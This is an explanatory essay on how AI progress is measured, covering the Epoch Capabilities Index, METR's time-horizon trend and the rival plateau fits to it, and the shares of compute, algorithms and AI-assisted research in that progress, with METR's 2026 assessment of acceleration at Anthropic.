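Benchmarks saturate so quickly that no single one can track progress for long. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 of them. The researchers work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, and Google DeepMind paid for the research.

They assume that each model has a single ability, *C*, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *α*. The expected score is

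score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

This is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100 percent. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. The slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point, and it is low when a benchmark mixes easy tasks with very hard ones.

The curve is flat at both ends, so equal steps in ability don't produce equal steps in the score. Here are the expected scores of four models on two benchmarks, both with a slope of 1.5:

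| Ability | Easy benchmark (difficulty 0) | Hard benchmark (difficulty 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1% |
| 1 | 82% | 5% |
| 2 | 95% | 18% |
| 3 | 99% | 50% |

Each model is exactly one unit better than the one before. On the easy benchmark the gains are 32 points, then 13, then 4, which looks like progress is stalling. On the hard one they are 4, 13 and 32, which looks like progress is accelerating rapidly. Someone who follows only one benchmark can't tell whether the rate of progress has changed or the models have just reached a different part of that benchmark's curve.

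We can put two benchmarks on one scale if some models have taken both. Suppose an old model took only the easy benchmark and a recent model took only the hard one, and each scored 50 percent. We can't compare those scores directly. But if a third model scored 82 percent on the easy benchmark and 5 percent on the hard one, it is one unit better than the old model and two units worse than the recent one. The recent model is therefore three units better than the old one.

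This example takes the slopes as known, but Ho and colleagues had to estimate them too. They collected 1,324 scores from 179 models and adjusted all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones. They didn't use release dates or the amount of compute each developer had used, so they didn't build in a trend over time. The estimated abilities still rose steadily with release date, by about 0.55 units a year among the best models.

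#### The public record

Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), now calculated from 41 benchmarks. It uses a different scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, as *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains. Existing scores can shift slightly when Epoch adds new results.

| Model | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
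| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

Benchmark scores fit the earlier explanation that frequent releases made GPT-5's improvement look smaller than it was. When Ho and colleagues included older models, they found GPT-4 about 0.6 units ahead of GPT-3, and GPT-5 about one unit ahead of GPT-4. The first figure is uncertain because they had few scores for the older models.

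### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Ho and colleagues also built a test for acceleration. They take the models that were the best when they were released and fit two straight lines, joined at a break, to those models' abilities over time. The break goes at the date that gives the best fit. They count it as an acceleration if the line after the break is more than twice as steep as the line before.

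They tested the method on invented data, for which they knew the right answer. They made up hundreds of models and 30 benchmarks, gave each model scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks, and added noise. When the pace of improvement doubled, the method usually detected the change within two or three months. But when the pace never changed, it still reported an acceleration 38 percent of the time on average.

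A 38 percent false-alarm rate makes an alarm fairly weak evidence. If you are 50 percent confident that an acceleration has occurred, and the method never misses a real one, an alarm should raise your confidence to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.38), or about 72 percent. Ho and colleagues recommend the method for spotting possible accelerations that deserve a closer look, not as proof by itself.

On the real data, the best-fitting break was in April 2024. Ability rose by 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 after, an increase of about 1.95 times, which is just short of the threshold. Epoch later found a similar change in the public index. Tech Jack Solutions gives Epoch's rates as 8.2 points a year before the break and 15.5 after, an increase of about 90 percent.

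More recent data make a false alarm less likely, because the faster pace has lasted. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, it rose by 17 points in 13 months, or about 16 a year. Progress on this index therefore sped up in 2024 and has since held roughly the new rate, without stalling or continuing to accelerate.

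Reasoning models are the obvious explanation for the change. Over the same period, models without reasoning training improved by only 6 points a year. But OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, five months after the estimated start of the acceleration. That estimate could easily be off by a few months, or something else could have started the acceleration and reasoning models then sustained it.

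The index is less useful for judging progress over a few months. The record rose by only two points between o1 in December 2024 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, but Epoch's 90 percent ranges for the two models were 140.9 to 143.7 and 142.6 to 147.3, so the true gain could have been close to zero or more than five points. At 14 points a year, a normal three-month gain is only 3.5 points, so it takes several releases to distinguish a stall from noise.

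### What the index leaves out

Epoch's scale has no natural zero. GPT-4 has 125.8 points and Astra has 167. If Epoch subtracted 100 from every model and every benchmark, they would have 25.8 and 67, but the formula would predict the same benchmark scores. Having 33 percent more points therefore doesn't mean that Astra is 33 percent more capable than GPT-4. Comparisons between gains are safer, because growth that is 90 percent faster stays 90 percent faster if Epoch adds or subtracts the same number everywhere or multiplies everything by ten.

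Even those comparisons depend on the logistic formula, which defines what counts as an equal step. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0 and 100 percent, and it fit the scores about as well. Using a different unit could change the apparent rate of progress much more. Ho and colleagues found that as ability rises steadily, the length of task that models can complete grows exponentially.

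The index also depends on which benchmarks people have built. When Ho and colleagues repeatedly dropped random subsets of the benchmarks, the yearly gain mostly stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units, so no single test determines the result. But splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would nearly double its influence without adding any information about the models.

The forum essay *General capability* raises a related objection, that people design benchmarks in response to the models they have. If a new kind of model is unusually good at mathematics, researchers will probably write more mathematics tests to find its limits. The index will then give mathematics more weight just as models are improving at it, and their overall progress will look faster than it is. Dropping benchmarks at random can't reveal this bias, because the remaining ones share it.

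Ho and colleagues checked whether developers had inflated the index by training for particular benchmarks or reporting only flattering scores. They compared 9 benchmarks on which major developers had published results with 10 on which none had. Models did only 0.12 units better on the first group, equal to two or three months of progress. Random groupings often produced differences about as large, so the gap is not clear evidence of cheating. But the check would not detect training that raised scores on both groups without making models more useful elsewhere.

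The claim that the index measures general ability is the hardest to establish. One number predicts most benchmark scores quite well, but Claude models, for instance, did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse than predicted on a test of identifying where a photograph was taken. Ho and colleagues note that their benchmarks probably lean toward mathematics and reasoning and cover only part of the work that people pay for.

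The index can't measure an ability that none of its benchmarks test. Hendrycks and colleagues gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero for long-term memory storage, though GPT-5 scored 24 points higher on the ECI. If AGI requires learning from experience over months, the index could keep rising by 14 points a year without that ability improving. To detect this, Epoch would need a benchmark that runs for months and scores a model on what it has learned since the first day.

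## Is growth exponential or levelling off?

Benchmark scores flatten as they near 100 percent. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, avoids this by measuring the length of the tasks a model can complete, which has no upper limit. Its chart of these lengths is probably the best-known evidence that AI is improving exponentially, or by the same factor in each equal period of time. Other researchers have fitted the same data with a curve that levels off.

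### How METR measures a time horizon

METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks range from small everyday programming steps to projects that take a working day or more. A task's length is the average time people took to complete it, or an estimate if nobody did. METR then runs each model on the same tasks, and software scores the results.

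Models succeed more often on short tasks than on long ones. METR describes this with the same kind of logistic curve that Ho and colleagues used to combine benchmarks. For a model with time horizon *h* and a task of length *t*,

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(log *h* − log *t*)))

Here *β* is the slope. The chance is 50 percent when *t* equals *h*, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives an 80 percent chance.

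The two can be far apart. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Those two points determine the rest of its curve:

| Chance of success | Task length in human time |
|---|---|
| 95% | 2 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 20% | 52 hours |

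So a horizon of nearly five hours doesn't mean that anyone can hand the model five hours of work and rely on the result. Marcus makes this objection to the whole chart in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. It is a good reason not to read the 50% horizon as a measure of what a model can do unsupervised, but it gives little reason to doubt the trend, because the 80% horizon has been rising too. That horizon had reached about 4 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview by early 2026, according to Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Naam also argues that horizons for real work inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter.

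### How fast the horizon has grown

In January 2026 METR re-estimated its horizons on a larger set of tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1. METR (2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. In March METR corrected a modelling error, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. The latest figure, from an update of 20 November 2026, is about a work week for GPT-6 Astra, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information.

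| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a work week |

From GPT-4 to GPT-5 the horizon grew 61-fold in 29 months, which is nearly six doublings of just under five months each. People quote several other doubling times, and they differ because they cover different models and different tasks:

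| Doubling time | Models | Tasks | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2019 to early 2025 | Original set | 3.3 times |
| 135 days | First eight months of 2025 | Original set | 6.5 times |
| 109 days | Since 2024 | Original set | 10 times |
| 89 days | Since 2024 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 17 times |
| 3.6 months | Recent frontier models | November 2026 set | 10 times |

The 135-day figure comes from *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025), which also gives 185 days for 2024 alone. Both imply slower growth than METR's later figures for the whole period since 2024. So few models set records each year that a handful of new ones can change the estimate a lot.

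The estimated growth rate also depends on the tasks used. Time Horizon 1.1 raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, dropped or repaired some confusing tasks, and ran on different software. These changes to METR's test cut the estimated doubling time since 2024 by nearly a fifth, from 109 days to 89.

Starting from GPT-5's 214-minute horizon in August 2025, a seven-month doubling time gives a horizon of about 13 hours by Astra's release in September 2026. A doubling time of 3.6 months gives about 43 hours, and 89 days gives about 76. Astra's reported horizon of a work week is close to 43 hours, so growth has been much faster than METR's original trend but probably slower than its fastest estimate.

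*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted that the pace would fall back toward seven months in 2026 or 2027. It argued that companies had sped up progress by rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, but couldn't keep expanding it that fast once it took up a large part of their computing budgets. One reader commented that the 80% series had already returned to its older, slower trend after o3. But the 80% horizon then rose within months from 27 minutes for Opus 4.5 to about 4 hours for Mythos Preview, though on a somewhat different set of tasks. The slowdown could still come in 2027, but the November figures don't show it.

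### Why the longest horizons are uncertain

To find where a model's success rate falls to 50 percent, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails, and by early 2026 it was running out of them. Its 95 percent range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR's David Rein warned that the measurement was "extremely noisy". METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called even the expanded set of tasks nearly saturated.

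The range for Mythos Preview was 8.5 to 55 hours. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more. A model with an even chance on each of five tasks has a 37.5 percent chance of solving either at least four or at most one. METR could therefore easily mistake an average model for a very strong or very weak one. It regards readings above 16 hours on this set as unreliable. In June it published three values for GPT-5.6 Sol and described its figures as not robust.

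METR responded by building longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported the results in November, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, says some of the new tasks would take people far longer than the old ones, but those lengths are estimates. Astra's time horizon of a work week is therefore better supported than a guess based on the old tasks would have been, but the human completion times behind it are less reliable than those for short tasks.

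The update also added tasks that call for judgment, and models did much worse on them. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The exponential trend covers tasks with answers that software can check, so these results don't contradict it, but they do limit what anyone can conclude from it about other work.

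#### How much do the human times matter?

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR timed a very small and unrepresentative group of people, and that its tasks are unrealistic. The tasks seldom involve scarce resources or mistakes with serious consequences, for example, and never involve other people or AI systems. The first objection affects every horizon on the chart, since all of them are measured by how long people take.

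*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much errors in the human completion times could matter. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between testers would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts would raise them by 28 to 47 percent. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

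The doubling time is more robust because it depends only on the ratios between horizons. If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, GPT-4's horizon becomes 7 minutes and GPT-5's becomes 428, but the ratio is still 61. An error would change the trend only if it were proportionally larger for long tasks than for short ones. That could have happened if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best testers, who would have finished sooner than ordinary testers. The long tasks would then look shorter than they are, and true growth would be faster than METR's figures show. ErnestScribbler couldn't check this without more data from METR.

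Multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor may not always make it harder for an AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that a task's difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of its length. Difficulty was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

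Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and o1 in December 2024, frontier models crossed the range of task lengths over which difficulty barely rises, so some of their growth in that period was easier than it looked. That range can't explain the growth since then, because Lee puts o1's time horizon at 40 minutes, and beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises almost in a straight line with the logarithm of task length.

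### A rival curve

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) argues that METR's data support a plateau about as well as exponential growth. The paper uses the 15 models that METR had classed as state of the art, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025.

Ge and colleagues' simpler alternative is a logistic curve over time. It starts almost exponential, gains the most hours per month at its midpoint, or inflection point, and then flattens toward a ceiling. METR had considered such a curve and found an inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues put it at 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

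Part of this difference probably comes from how each analysis measures error. METR fits its trend to the logarithms of the horizons, so a 20 percent error counts the same for any model. Ge and colleagues fitted their logistic curve to the horizons themselves and minimized the squared error, so a 20 percent error adds 0.49 to the total for a horizon of 3.5 minutes and about 1,830 for one of 214 minutes. A curve fitted this way mostly follows the last few models, and a few points can easily look like either a straight line or a gentle bend.

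Their other model tries to explain the growth as well as describe it. It splits a model's ability into the base model, which comes mostly from pretraining, and the later training in reasoning:

horizon = *γ*₁ × base × (1 + *γ*₂ × reasoning)

Base and reasoning each follow a logistic curve over time, and *γ*₁ and *γ*₂ are constants. The reasoning term is zero for a model without reasoning training. Ge and colleagues multiply the two parts because reasoning adds little to a weak base model and a lot to a strong one.

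Two parts that each level off can produce something that looks exponential for a long time, as these invented numbers show:

| Period | Base | Reasoning multiplier | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 1.3 | 7.8 |
| 5 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 6 | 9 | 3.5 | 31.5 |
| 7 | 10 | 6 | 60 |
| 8 | 10 | 7 | 70 |
| 9 | 10 | 7.2 | 72 |

The product roughly doubles in each of six consecutive periods, although the base is already slowing by the sixth. Growth then almost stops, because reasoning has slowed too and nothing has replaced it. Ge and colleagues prove more generally that, for any number of logistic curves with evenly spaced midpoints, growth continues at a declining percentage rate until the last midpoint and then levels off.

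When they fitted the model to METR's data, the base part had its midpoint on 21 November 2024 and the reasoning part on 6 June 2026. The projection stayed close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, then flattened. They expected a plateau unless researchers made another breakthrough comparable to reasoning.

The two-part model had a mean squared error of 204, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. This is weak evidence, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. Their model has more adjustable parameters, they tested it on the same data they had fitted it to, and METR hadn't tried to minimize squared error. The single logistic curve had an error of only 27, but Ge and colleagues had chosen its parameters to minimize that error. They present the plateau as a plausible alternative that deserves attention, not as a refutation of METR.

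### Why the early data fit both curves

A logistic curve with ceiling *K* has the formula *L* = *K* / (1 + *a*e^(−*rt*)), where *t* is now the date and *a* and *r* are constants. Long before the midpoint, it is almost the same as the exponential *E* = (*K*/*a*)e^(*rt*). Dividing one by the other gives

*L* / *E* = 1 − *L* / *K*

The logistic curve therefore falls short of the matching exponential by exactly the share of its ceiling that it has reached. For a ceiling of 100 hours and an early doubling time of 3.6 months, the two curves compare like this:

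| Months from start | Logistic | Exponential | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1.01 hours | 1% |
| 12 | 10 hours | 11.1 hours | 10% |
| 18 | 25 hours | 33.3 hours | 25% |
| 24 | 50 hours | 100 hours | 50% |
| 35 | 90 hours | 900 hours | 90% |

After a year, the exponential and logistic curves differ by 10 percent. The lower end of METR's range for Opus 4.6 was 58 percent below its central estimate, so a single estimate that uncertain couldn't reliably distinguish the curves even at 24 months, when the logistic is halfway to its ceiling. Fitting a trend to many models helps, but an exponential with a slightly longer doubling time can still account for much of the shortfall.

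So a good exponential fit up to 2025 was not evidence against a ceiling of a few weeks or months. For the same reason, Ge and colleagues couldn't establish a ceiling from a slight bend in the last few data points.

### How the plateau prediction has fared

Later models have ruled out the single logistic curve. Its midpoint was in June 2025, when it would have reached half its ceiling. Even if it had already reached 214 minutes by then, the horizon METR gave GPT-5 two months later, its ceiling would be 428 minutes, or about 7 hours. The lower end of the range for Mythos Preview is 8.5 hours, and Astra's horizon is several times higher.

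The two-part model is harder to test, because it predicted no visible departure from METR's exponential before July 2026. It still had a ceiling, since each part could at most double after its own midpoint, so the product could grow less than fourfold from 6 June 2026. Extrapolating from GPT-5's 214 minutes at METR's original seven-month doubling time gives a horizon of a little under 10 hours that June, and therefore a ceiling below 40 hours. The ceiling in the actual fit would have been lower, because the base part had been flattening for 18 months by then.

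Astra, released three months after that midpoint, had a horizon of about 40 hours. One uncertain measurement can't rule out the plateau model, but it suggests that growth was faster than both the plateau and the seven-month exponential predicted. METR's review of Anthropic's internal data also suggests faster growth. It found that the company's own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

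OpenAI has since published the perplexity of its base models, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Ge and colleagues therefore seem to have been right to assume that base models had levelled off and that reasoning had kept overall progress going, at least at OpenAI.

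But perplexity began improving again with GPT-5.3, and by a lot. A single logistic curve can't flatten and then steepen again. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is partly an artifact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that it tested the models on only a small amount of text.

Adding another logistic curve for the new pretraining gains would make the two-part model fit the data, and the result might even be a good account of how AI progresses. But the model would no longer predict a plateau unless there were some reason to think that no further curve was coming. Ge and colleagues accept that METR's data can't provide such a reason, and leave the question to people who know the technology.

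### Which readings would separate the curves?

If Astra's figure of 40 hours in September 2026 is correct, growth could continue at the current pace, fall back to doubling every seven months, or level off. One example of levelling off is a logistic curve with an early doubling time of 3.6 months and a ceiling of 80 hours, which puts Astra at the midpoint.

| Date | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months | Ceiling of 80 hours |
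|---|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | 127 hours | 72 hours | 61 hours |
| September 2027 | 403 hours | 131 hours | 73 hours |
| September 2028 | 4,060 hours | 431 hours | 79 hours |

A reading of around 400 hours in September 2027 would be strong evidence that the current pace had continued. A reading of 70 hours in March 2027 would suggest a slowdown, but it wouldn't show whether growth had become a slower exponential or was about to stop. Those two cases differ by a factor of only 1.8 in September 2027. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in human times could produce a factor of 2.3, so such an error could hide the difference if it affected only the newest and longest tasks. By September 2028 the two cases differ by a factor of more than five, so METR could probably tell them apart even with inaccurate human times.

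These comparisons need tasks long enough for models to fail. METR's figure of "at least 16 hours" for Mythos Preview reflects the limit of the test, and a series of such figures would look flat however fast the models were improving. To measure a horizon of 400 hours directly, METR would have to pay skilled people to spend ten working weeks or more on a single task, and enough of them would have to succeed to give an average.

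## Does progress come from compute, ideas or AI itself?

Benchmark scores and time horizons don't show why models are getting better. Developers can train models with more compute, find better methods, or use AI to do more of the research. The mix of these affects how long progress can last. Spending on compute can't outgrow the economy forever, and good ideas may become harder to find. AI could help more with research as models improve, which would speed up progress further.

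### Adding up the growth

Effective compute combines compute and ideas in one quantity. It is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability a method yields from a given amount of compute. If training compute grows fivefold in a year and efficiency triples, effective compute grows 15-fold. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log(effective compute) = log(training compute) + log(algorithmic efficiency)

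Growth rates measured this way add up, so we can calculate each one's share of the total. In this example, compute accounts for log 5 / log 15, or 59 percent, and better methods for the other 41 percent.

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Spending has grown more slowly, partly because chips do more calculations per dollar each year. A 2024 study led by Epoch's Ben Cottier found that the cost of the largest training runs had grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016. Developers' revenue, which helps pay for the compute, has been accelerating. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the frontier companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew by a factor of 3.2 in 2024, 4.7 in 2025, and 8 on an annualized basis in the first part of 2026.

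Spending that rises this fast could hide a fall in research productivity. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, defines research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the number of researchers working on it. The density of computer chips had kept doubling on schedule for decades, as Moore's law predicted, but each doubling now took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity had therefore fallen by about 94 percent.

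AI might show the same pattern. Suppose a lab gains 14 points a year on Epoch's ECI while its budget rises from $1 billion to $2.4 billion and then to $5.8 billion. Its capabilities progress steadily, but its returns on spending regress from 14 points per billion dollars in the first year to 5.8 in the second and 2.4 in the third.

That comparison is a little unfair to the researchers. If each additional point takes a fixed multiple of effective compute, each will need a larger increase in effective compute than the last, even if researchers improve their methods as quickly as ever. To apply Bloom's measure to AI, we should divide the growth of algorithmic efficiency by research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites studies suggesting that software and AI algorithms have diminishing returns, so steady improvement takes more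 and more effort.

### Why estimates of algorithmic progress differ

Researchers have estimated that algorithmic efficiency grows by anything from 3 to 60 times a year. With training compute growing fivefold a year, the choice makes a large difference to how much of the progress compute seems to supply:

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Yearly growth in effective compute | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|
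| 3 times | 15 times | 59% |
| 6 times | 30 times | 47% |
| 16 times | 80 times | 37% |
| 60 times | 300 times | 28% |

If compute stopped growing and nothing else changed, progress would continue at 41 to 72 percent of its old rate, depending on the estimate. It might slow more than that, because labs use compute to test new ideas as well as to train finished models.

The estimates differ mainly because they measure different things. The figure of about 3 comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and others, which found that the compute models needed to predict text equally well halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Cunningham and colleagues give a similar figure for one fixed target, matching GPT-2 at predicting text. The training time needed to do this fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 a year. Neither figure includes improvements made after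 pretraining, such as training a model to reason.

The figure of about 6 comes from the later work by Ho and colleagues that put many benchmarks on one scale. They compared the compute of models with similar benchmark ability, so their estimate also reflects better data and better training after pretraining.

Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the range of 16 to 60× per year. Scher measured how quickly the compute needed for an ability falls after a model first achieves it. Catching up is easier than getting there first because developers know the ability is achievable and can train a small model on a large one's answers. A high catch-up rate means that last year's abilities soon need much less compute, but it doesn't show that the frontier is advancing at the same rate.

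#### Gains that appear only at large scale

All these estimates treat compute and ideas as separate factors, but Hans Gundlach and colleagues found a problem with that in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They tried to explain an earlier estimate that methods became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed important innovations from small models one at a time and measured how much more compute the models then needed. The innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and they estimated that others in the literature added less than another tenfold, for a total of less than 100-fold.

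Most of the missing gain came from the switch from the LSTM, an older network design, to the transformer. The transformer's advantage grows with compute, so it barely shows in tests on small models. When Gundlach and colleagues allowed for this, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain.

Gains from growing compute can be mistaken for gains from new ideas. Suppose a design's advantage over its predecessor doubles whenever compute grows tenfold. If compute grows fivefold a year, the measured advantage grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year, even if nobody invents anything after the first year. Growth accounting would count those gains as algorithmic progress, but they would stop if compute stopped growing.

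So even the 41 percent in the lowest estimate may be too high for what ideas could achieve without more compute, and a small lab can't expect the same gains from published methods as a large one.

### What METR found at Anthropic

None of these estimates shows how much of the research AI itself is doing. An outsider has to look inside a lab to find out, as METR did at Anthropic for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Its staff reviewed benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures for training compute and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They published their findings on 5 November 2026 as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

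Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They stressed that this estimate was uncertain and said they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

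That interval doesn't account for every source of uncertainty. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1, which would leave hardly any acceleration to explain, to 2.9, depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks. The estimate drops to 1.4 when other labs' models are included.

The result also depends on models that the public can't use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three that finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 times in its documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5, and Infobae attributes METR's higher figure to the newer, unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the internal models rule out a single jump when Claude Mythos came out with no lasting change of pace,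 which one could argue for from the public models alone.

#### How much of it is due to AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

The 80 percent is AI's share of the acceleration, not of all Anthropic's progress. If the old rate was 1 and the new rate is 1.9, AI accounts for 80 percent of the additional 0.9, or 0.72, which is about 38 percent of the current rate. Employees told METR that AI mostly helped people with their research and rarely made fully autonomous contributions, though there were signs that this would soon change.

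METR also lists ways it could be wrong. The AECI emphasizes tasks that software can check, so the acceleration may be smaller on other work. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. On the other hand, some growth rates had risen again recently, and AI might soon take over more of the research.

The hardest problem for outsiders is that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR acknowledges that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgment far more than is ideal. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that revealing what was driving the speed-up would give others a roadmap for going faster (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

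His reason is plausible, and METR takes no payment for its assessments. But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month and could benefit from appearing ahead. The published figures are decent evidence that Anthropic has sped up, but the claim that AI is the main cause depends much more on trusting METR.

#### Anthropic's own account

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. According to Benzinga (2026), the company had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate.

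METR also read a private version of that report, and Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes how it differed from the public one. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from one of the private indicators that progress was running at 1.97 times its old rate, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

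METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had criticized the evidence in Anthropic's previous report, from February, which relied partly on a survey with a small sample and coarse questions.

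The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic meets it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. In a filing for its share sale in early November, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" that threshold. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks, including where it stood against the policy.

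### How much faster would researchers have to work?

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, starts from the fact that better algorithms supply only part of the growth in effective compute.

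Call the baseline growth rate 1, and let compute supply a share *s* of it. Algorithms supply the remaining 1 − *s*. If total growth doubles to 2 and compute stays on its old trend, algorithms now have to supply 2 − *s*. They must therefore improve faster by a factor of

(2 − *s*) / (1 − *s*)

If compute accounted for a third of the baseline growth, the factor is 2.5. If it accounted for half, the factor is 3. The disagreement over algorithmic efficiency has little effect on the factor, since the shares in the table above, from 28 to 59 percent, give values between 2.4 and 3.5.

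Researchers also need compute for experiments, so their labor is only one input to better algorithms. Cotra uses a simple Cobb-Douglas model, a standard formula in economics, and assumes that labor and experiments matter equally:

pace of algorithmic progress = √(labor × experiment compute)

If experiment compute stays on trend, making progress 2.5 times as fast takes about 6 times as much labor (2.5²), and making it 3 times as fast takes 9 times as much. Because METR's estimates are uncertain, Cotra widens the range of speed-ups in progress to between 2 and 3 times and gets a labor speed-up of 4 to 9 times.

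She then raises it to perhaps 10, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Suppose each new improvement takes 10 percent more work than the last. A lab that makes 10 improvements a year needs 2.6 times as much labor by the end of the year, which it might get by hiring. A lab that makes 25 needs 10.8 times as much. If it hires at the same rate as before, AI has to supply another fourfold speed-up each year to keep up the new pace. If AI stopped getting more helpful, its boost to progress would be temporary, and the pace would gradually fall again.

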